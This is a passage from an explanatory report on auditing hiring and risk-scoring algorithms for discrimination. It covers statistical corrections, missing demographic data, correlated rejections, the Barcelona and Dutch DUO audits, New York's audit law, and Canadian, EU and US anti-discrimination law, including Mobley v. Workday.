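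Testing hundreds of positions also creates a risk of false alarms. Even if all 772 models treated the groups alike, a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20 would flag about 39 of them. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 per cent. It starts from each position's *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

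The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them with a rising series of limits. For five positions, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last *p*-value within its limit and flags that position and all those before it. If the values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.3, the auditor flags three positions, whereas an uncorrected test would flag four. In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions flagged as disadvantaging Black applicants from 136 to 82. The uncorrected results may still matter in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

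### Applicants who do not state their race

About 60 per cent of the applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race, or test positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported theirs. They are probably right about the number of people affected. But missing answers can raise or lower an impact ratio if the people who answer fare differently from those who don't.

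Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far missing answers about group membership could change an impact ratio. Suppose a system selects half of group A and 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group B, while another 150 applicants do not state their group. If all 150 belonged to B and the system rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 20 per cent and its impact ratio 0.4. If the system selected them all, the ratio would be 1.6.

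An auditor can narrow this range by checking how many of the 150 the system selected. If it selected 75, then in the worst case all 75 rejected applicants belonged to B and none of the 75 selected did. B's rate would then be 50 of 175, or 29 per cent, and its ratio 0.57. The range is still wide, so employers need to persuade more applicants to answer.

### Rejected by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, they can all reject a person for the same reason. If four employers each rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants independently, about 3 per cent of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time. In the pymetrics data, 10 per cent of people who made four applications were rejected every time. Among those who made ten, 4 per cent were, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the decisions were independent, though only 522 people made exactly ten. The researchers'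 own calculation, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

Forty-two models each served more than one company. More often, companies used different models but the same game results. Because pymetrics kept those results for 330 days, one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

It is less clear how much of the repeated rejection came from sharing a vendor, because employers that decided separately would also reject weak candidates more often. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pattern with the field experiment at 108 large American firms, where repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed their fictitious candidates to be about equally attractive, so the comparison could not show how often every employer rejects a real weak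 candidate.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 related positions to reduce the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Job seekers rarely know which employers share a vendor. An employer that audits only its own system cannot detect correlated rejections across employers, but the vendor can, as can a court or regulator that obtains the vendor's records. This is one reason the lawsuit against Workday, another hiring software company, matters.

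### Following candidates through the whole process

A model is often one of several stages at which candidates drop out. If women's chance of passing is 90 per cent of men's at each of three stages, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's chance of passing all three is only 73 per cent of men's (0.9³).

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited all seven stages of the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, from receiving a vacancy to the employer's final choice. In between, an agency analyst chose search terms, entered them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and drew up a shortlist from the results. The data covered about 497,000 pairs of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

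Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

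There was no clear difference for salaries below €15,000. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77. The records contained almost nobody older, although people aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. An impact ratio cannot detect such exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell notes that data cleaning could also have caused this gap in the records.

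The audit could not show whether the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates caused the gaps. It had no data on skills or experience, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did. The reassuring figure for hiring is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

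### Auditing without protected attributes

Some auditors have no data on protected attributes. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried to find disadvantaged groups without such data. They examined a system that DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, used from 2012 to 2023 to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The system, a simple points rule rather than machine learning, gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

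The researchers used a program to group 214,599 students from 2014 by education, age and distance from their parents. The program starts with all the students in one group, then repeatedly splits the group with the most even mix of high-risk and other ratings. It produced three groups, in which DUO had rated 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students as high risk. The researchers then used totals from the national statistics office to estimate that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in these groups had a non-European migration background.

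A search for the worst-treated group will always find one, even in random data. The researchers therefore searched 80 per cent of the records and tested the resulting groups on the other 20 per cent, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

DUO's system was an easy case because the program grouped students by the same three features that the rule used. Anyone could see from the rule that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, but the link with migration background came from official statistics. For a hiring model with hundreds of features, this method could suggest which applicants to investigate, but an employer would still need a survey or outside figures to learn their demographic backgrounds.

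### A procedure for repeated audits

The auditor should test each position at each employer separately, using the threshold that the employer actually applies. The tests should cover each stage and the process from start to finish. If a position has too few applicants, the auditor can calculate the gap within each of several similar positions and average the gaps, which avoids the misleading total in the two-job example.

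The groups should include combinations of protected attributes. In the pymetrics data, only 1.75 per cent of positions disadvantaged women as a whole. But 43.84 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions that disadvantaged Black women, compared with 25.87 per cent for Black applicants overall. The auditor should also compare the applicants with the local workforce, to detect groups that never reach the system.

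The sample size an auditor needs depends on the selection rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between rates of 50 and 40 per cent, an auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group. For a gap between 5 and 4 per cent, which gives the same impact ratio, the number is about 6,700. With 30 applicants in each group and rates near 50 per cent, a gap must reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups are selected at similar rates.

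A full audit should also include a blind re-assessment of a random sample of the applicants the model rejected, because selection rates do not show who could have done the job.

The Barcelona results show why one audit is not enough. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to correct it. Overall shortlisting rates halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which would shrink the gap by itself, but assuming half the candidates were women, the impact ratio also rose, from about 0.69 to 0.87. A sensible schedule would be a quarterly check and a full annual audit, with another full audit whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the threshold. Frequent checks produce more false alarms, so the correction for multiple tests should cover them too.

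An independent auditor needs access to the data and the right to publish. Under Bommasani and colleagues' agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review their findings and could remove confidential information but could not veto publication. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an auditing company with a commercial interest in the continuous evaluation that the study recommends, but the changes in Barcelona support the recommendation.

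The employer should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. These are reasonable rules:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8, but chance could explain it | Collect more data and have people review the rejected applications |
| Ratio below 0.8 and significant after correction | Stop automatic rejections for that position, reconsider people already rejected, and correct the model |
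| The gap returns after correction, or nobody can show that the scores predict good work | Withdraw the model |
| The vendor refuses to provide the data for an audit | Stop using the system |

A statistically significant gap also needs an explanation when the ratio is above 0.8. In the pymetrics data, the overall difference between Black and White applicants passed the four-fifths rule but was far too large to be due to chance.

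### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, the law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July. Employers must commission a yearly independent audit that covers race, sex and combinations of the two. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to act on the results.

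For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions. Of the 26 that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

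The published results were probably better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But several auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while the fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

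Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, because one audit can report dozens of ratios. Most of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the worst case, the missing data could have put 70 per cent of the ratios below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the worst case would be 28 per cent. Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator.

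Employers can also publish an audit based on data pooled from other companies, even if it includes little or none of their own data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge different jobs and employers. Such an audit would have made pymetrics look fair despite the 82 positions that failed, because its overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.90.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. The law's record therefore provides little evidence about whether well-enforced audits reduce discrimination, but it is good evidence against letting employers decide whether they are covered and relying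 on publicity to hold them accountable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and the regulator publish every audit in one place. This would make it harder to hide a bad result, but lawmakers would still have to decide which results should stop an employer from using the tool.

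## Which laws enforce non-discrimination

New York's audit law achieved little because employers decided whether it covered them, whereas ordinary discrimination law lets the person harmed start the case. Unlike the voluntary Montreal Declaration, binding law gives someone the right to complain, sets out who must prove what, provides a remedy, and often imposes a duty to keep evidence. Collier and Burke could take their complaint about St George's to a commission because Britain had a Race Relations Act. The burden of proof is especially important in cases about software, because the applicant sees only a rejection and the company holds the data.

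### Canada

Canadian human rights law applies to a rule's discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. The Supreme Court established this in the 1985 O'Malley case, in which an employer required a Seventh-day Adventist shop assistant to work on Saturdays. Under *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012), a complainant must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered a disadvantage, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. The organisation then has to justify what it did. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines, while provincial laws cover most other employers.

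The Supreme Court of Canada's 1999 Meiorin decision, on a fitness test for forest firefighters, is one of the most useful rulings for judging a trained model. Tawney Meiorin had done the work satisfactorily but lost her job because she took 49.4 seconds too long over a 2.5-kilometre run. Between 65 and 70 per cent of men passed the test at their first attempts, compared with 35 per cent of women, an impact ratio of roughly 0.5. Researchers had set the standard by measuring firefighters, mostly men, without analysing the women separately.

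The court held that describing people who already do a job does not show what the job requires, and Meiorin got her job back. An employer must show that a standard is rationally connected to the job, that it adopted the standard in good faith, and that it could not accommodate the people affected without undue hardship. The pymetrics models would be open to the same objection because they learned to recognise applicants who resembled current employees.

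Federal departments must also follow the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. Before using a system, a department must publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must also test the data for unintended bias and, since a 2023 amendment, the model as well. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Because the directive is internal government policy, someone harmed by a department that ignores it needs other grounds for a remedy, such as human rights law or judicial review.

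The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have put similar duties on companies. Those responsible for high-impact systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of "biased output", meaning unjustified disadvantage on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving biased output to be addressed under existing human rights and privacy law.

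Quebec has gone further on explanations. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy law has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. On request, the business must disclose the personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision. The person can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. This could give a rejected applicant grounds for a complaint under Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which defines discrimination by its effect. But the applicant learns only about their own case, not the selection rates. A firm might also escape the duty by having an employee approve every result.

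Canadian law can allow organisations to collect the data that an audit needs. The Canadian Human Rights Act permits them to gather information on protected characteristics for a programme to reduce disadvantage, and such a programme does not count as discrimination. Quebec's Charter is stricter about job applications, where an employer may require an answer about race or sex only if it relates to a genuine job requirement or an existing affirmative action programme. An employer with neither should probably make the question voluntary.

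### The European Union

European equality law helps claimants who cannot see how a system makes decisions. Under two directives adopted in 2000, on race and on employment, a claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove there was none. The Court of Justice had already applied similar reasoning in the 1989 Danfoss case. Women at the Danish company earned less than men on average, and employees could not tell how it calculated their pay. The court ruled that the employer had to prove its pay system was not discriminatory. A rejected applicant who can show unequal selection rates could make the same argument about an opaque hiring model.

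The AI Act adds duties that apply before anybody complains. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, lending, education and public benefits. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, particularly where outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and as free of errors as possible.

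An accurate record of biased decisions could meet those quality standards. Article 10(2)(d) is more useful for addressing historical bias because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Writing down the assumption that "panel gradings represent fitness for medicine" would have exposed the fault at St George's before any training.

These duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Older papers give dates in August 2026 and August 2027. The equality directives apply in the meantime.

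The Omnibus also changed the conditions for using sensitive data. European data protection law normally prohibits processing information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The new Article 4a adds an exception for finding and correcting bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data only where strictly necessary and, as DLA Piper explains, only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that providers must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception also covers providers and deployers (users) of other AI systems and models.

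Deleting ethnicity data makes repeated audits harder. A gap can return when the applicants change, and the company must collect the data again to detect it. It can keep the totals for each group if they are large enough not to identify anyone. Sex and age are not in the restricted categories, so companies can test for gaps by sex or age under ordinary data protection rules.

Permission to use ethnicity in testing does not extend to using it in decisions. Reweighting training data could fall within Article 4a, but a separate threshold for each ethnic group would probably still be direct discrimination. In the Marschall case of 1997, the Court of Justice accepted a preference for equally qualified women in promotion only because the rule allowed for an individual assessment of each candidate, which an automatic score adjustment does not.

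### Disparate impact in three steps

American disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. For certain jobs, the company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, so the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. The Court was interpreting Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

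A case now has three steps. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government on the law, argued for a reading of each step that would be much harder on claimants:

| Step | Statute | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes it | The claimant must also rule out outside factors and other practices, starting with the complaint |
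| Business justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | It is enough that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The claimant shows that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The claimant needs specific evidence that the alternative is available and equally effective |

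In the running example, a model that copies the assessors' labels selects 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. If the model alone produced that gap, the claimant would have completed the first step. The employer would then have to show that the assessors' judgments relate to the job. If the employer succeeded, the claimant could propose a model trained on blind re-assessments, which would select 50 per cent of each group and make fewer real mistakes. Under the 2026 opinion, the employer would start with a presumption that its selection method was job related.

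### Federal withdrawal and state law

The opinion followed a year of federal retreat from disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

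On 30 June 2026, three weeks after the opinion, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. But Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. Applicants can still sue, and state agencies can enforce state law.

Some states have added rules specifically for automated hiring. California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years since October 2025, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from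 using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case tests whether a software vendor, as well as the employer, can be liable. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools were trained on biased data and reproduced employers' preferences.

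Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She asked the company to consider a vendor that secretly built a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would not have discriminated intentionally, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be responsible. She reasoned that a spreadsheet company is different because its software takes no part in choosing applicants, even if an employer uses it to sort them by age.

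In the same order, the court dismissed two other arguments but let the disparate impact claims proceed. It ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find candidates for employers. It also ruled that Mobley had not given facts to show that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing about a bad effect is not the same as intending it.

In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim if they had applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. The order meant only that the claims were similar enough for the court to notify other applicants. It was not a class certification or a finding of discrimination, and Workday could challenge the grouping once both sides had exchanged evidence.

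Workday argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Judge Lin answered that such differences would not defeat the case if the plaintiffs could use statistics to prove the net effect of a common system. That helped the plaintiffs at this stage, but relying on a net effect could hurt them later if the combined results look fair. The pymetrics models, for example, passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for many individual positions.

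HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had read the law the way Workday does. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a further order of 22 June. The order allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. It also allowed a claim that the tools treat medical leave as a proxy for illness. It dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because she had not asked permission to add it, without deciding whether the claim had merit. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal on the age claim.

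More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In its response of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

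That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejection. A better test would compare selection rates by age. Suppose employers with the feature interviewed 10 per cent of younger applicants and 6 per cent of older ones, while similar employers without it interviewed 10 and 9 per cent. The ratio of older to younger applicants' selection rates would be 0.6 with the feature and 0.9 without it, which would suggest that the feature contributed to the disparity. But Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Graduation years, which Lin had suggested using to work out whom to notify, could help to estimate the missing ages. On 9 March 2027, she is due to hear the request for class actions and Workday's motion to break up the age group.

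### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact liability pushes employers into the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to track the racial makeup of its workforce and adjust it. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case.

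The concern is reasonable, because a nervous employer might accept extra people at random to equalise its selection rates rather than face a long legal argument about whether its test was valid.

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026. As Husch Blackwell reports, they point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, a standard that does not require intent. They say the opinion offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into racial decisions and relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal safeguards that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

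For inherited bias, the defenders have the better argument. A developer can train a model on unfair records without intending to harm anyone. In Mobley's case, the claim of intent failed, but the disparate impact claim went forward on the same alleged facts. If courts adopted the department's standard, an employer could probably defend a model that scores applicants by their similarity to its current staff by saying that it found the scores helpful. Mobley might also have lost his race claim at the outset under that standard, because the court inferred causation from the number and timing of his rejections, with no evidence yet of how the tools worked.

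The two views have different consequences for a developer who wants to correct a model:

| Correction | Established reading | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A label that measures the job better | Lawful | Lawful if accuracy is the reason |
| Choosing the equally accurate model with the smallest racial gap | Supported by the third step | At risk, because race is the reason for the choice |
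| Reweighting or a constraint based on race | Unsettled, but easier to defend before use | Probably intentional discrimination |
| Separate thresholds by race | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The second row shows a problem with the department's position. Its opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the opinion also keeps the statute's third step, which penalises an employer for refusing an equally good practice that has less racial impact. An employer that adopts such a practice because it has less racial impact, as the statute intends, is therefore basing its decision on racial results.

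In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to throwing out results after people had taken the exam, but it also said briefly that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before scoring any applicants is in a stronger legal position than one who changes the ranking afterwards. The case did not involve machine learning, so it does not settle whether training a model under a racial constraint counts as the kind of test design the Court allowed.

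Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for unintended bias. Stopping would be a mistake, since private claimants can still sue and an employer without records would struggle to defend itself. Measuring a gap does not commit the employer to using race to close it. When a test reveals a gap, the safest response under either reading is to look for the faulty label, irrelevant feature or badly chosen threshold behind it, and to record why the replacement predicts job performance better.
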